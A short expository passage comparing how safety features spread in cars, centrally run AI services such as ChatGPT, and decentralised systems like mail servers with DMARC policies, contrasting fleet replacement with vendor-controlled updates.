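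An update can only use the equipment a product already has. Old cars without the camera or radar that automatic braking needs therefore have to be replaced, as do connected devices that no longer get updates.

A company that runs its own service, such as ChatGPT, does not have to wait for customers to replace anything, so the 22 or 23 years that a required car feature takes to spread are a poor forecast for chatbots. The wait before a feature becomes mandatory is more comparable. Stability control was on sale for 16 years before the law required it on every new car, and a software company can also leave a finished protection optional for years.

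Once every new car has a safety feature, the feature spreads as people scrap old cars, even if no owner thinks about it. Many separate operators control mail servers and routers, and no comparable process removes old settings from them. The owner of a domain, for instance, can renew it every year without changing its DMARC policy.
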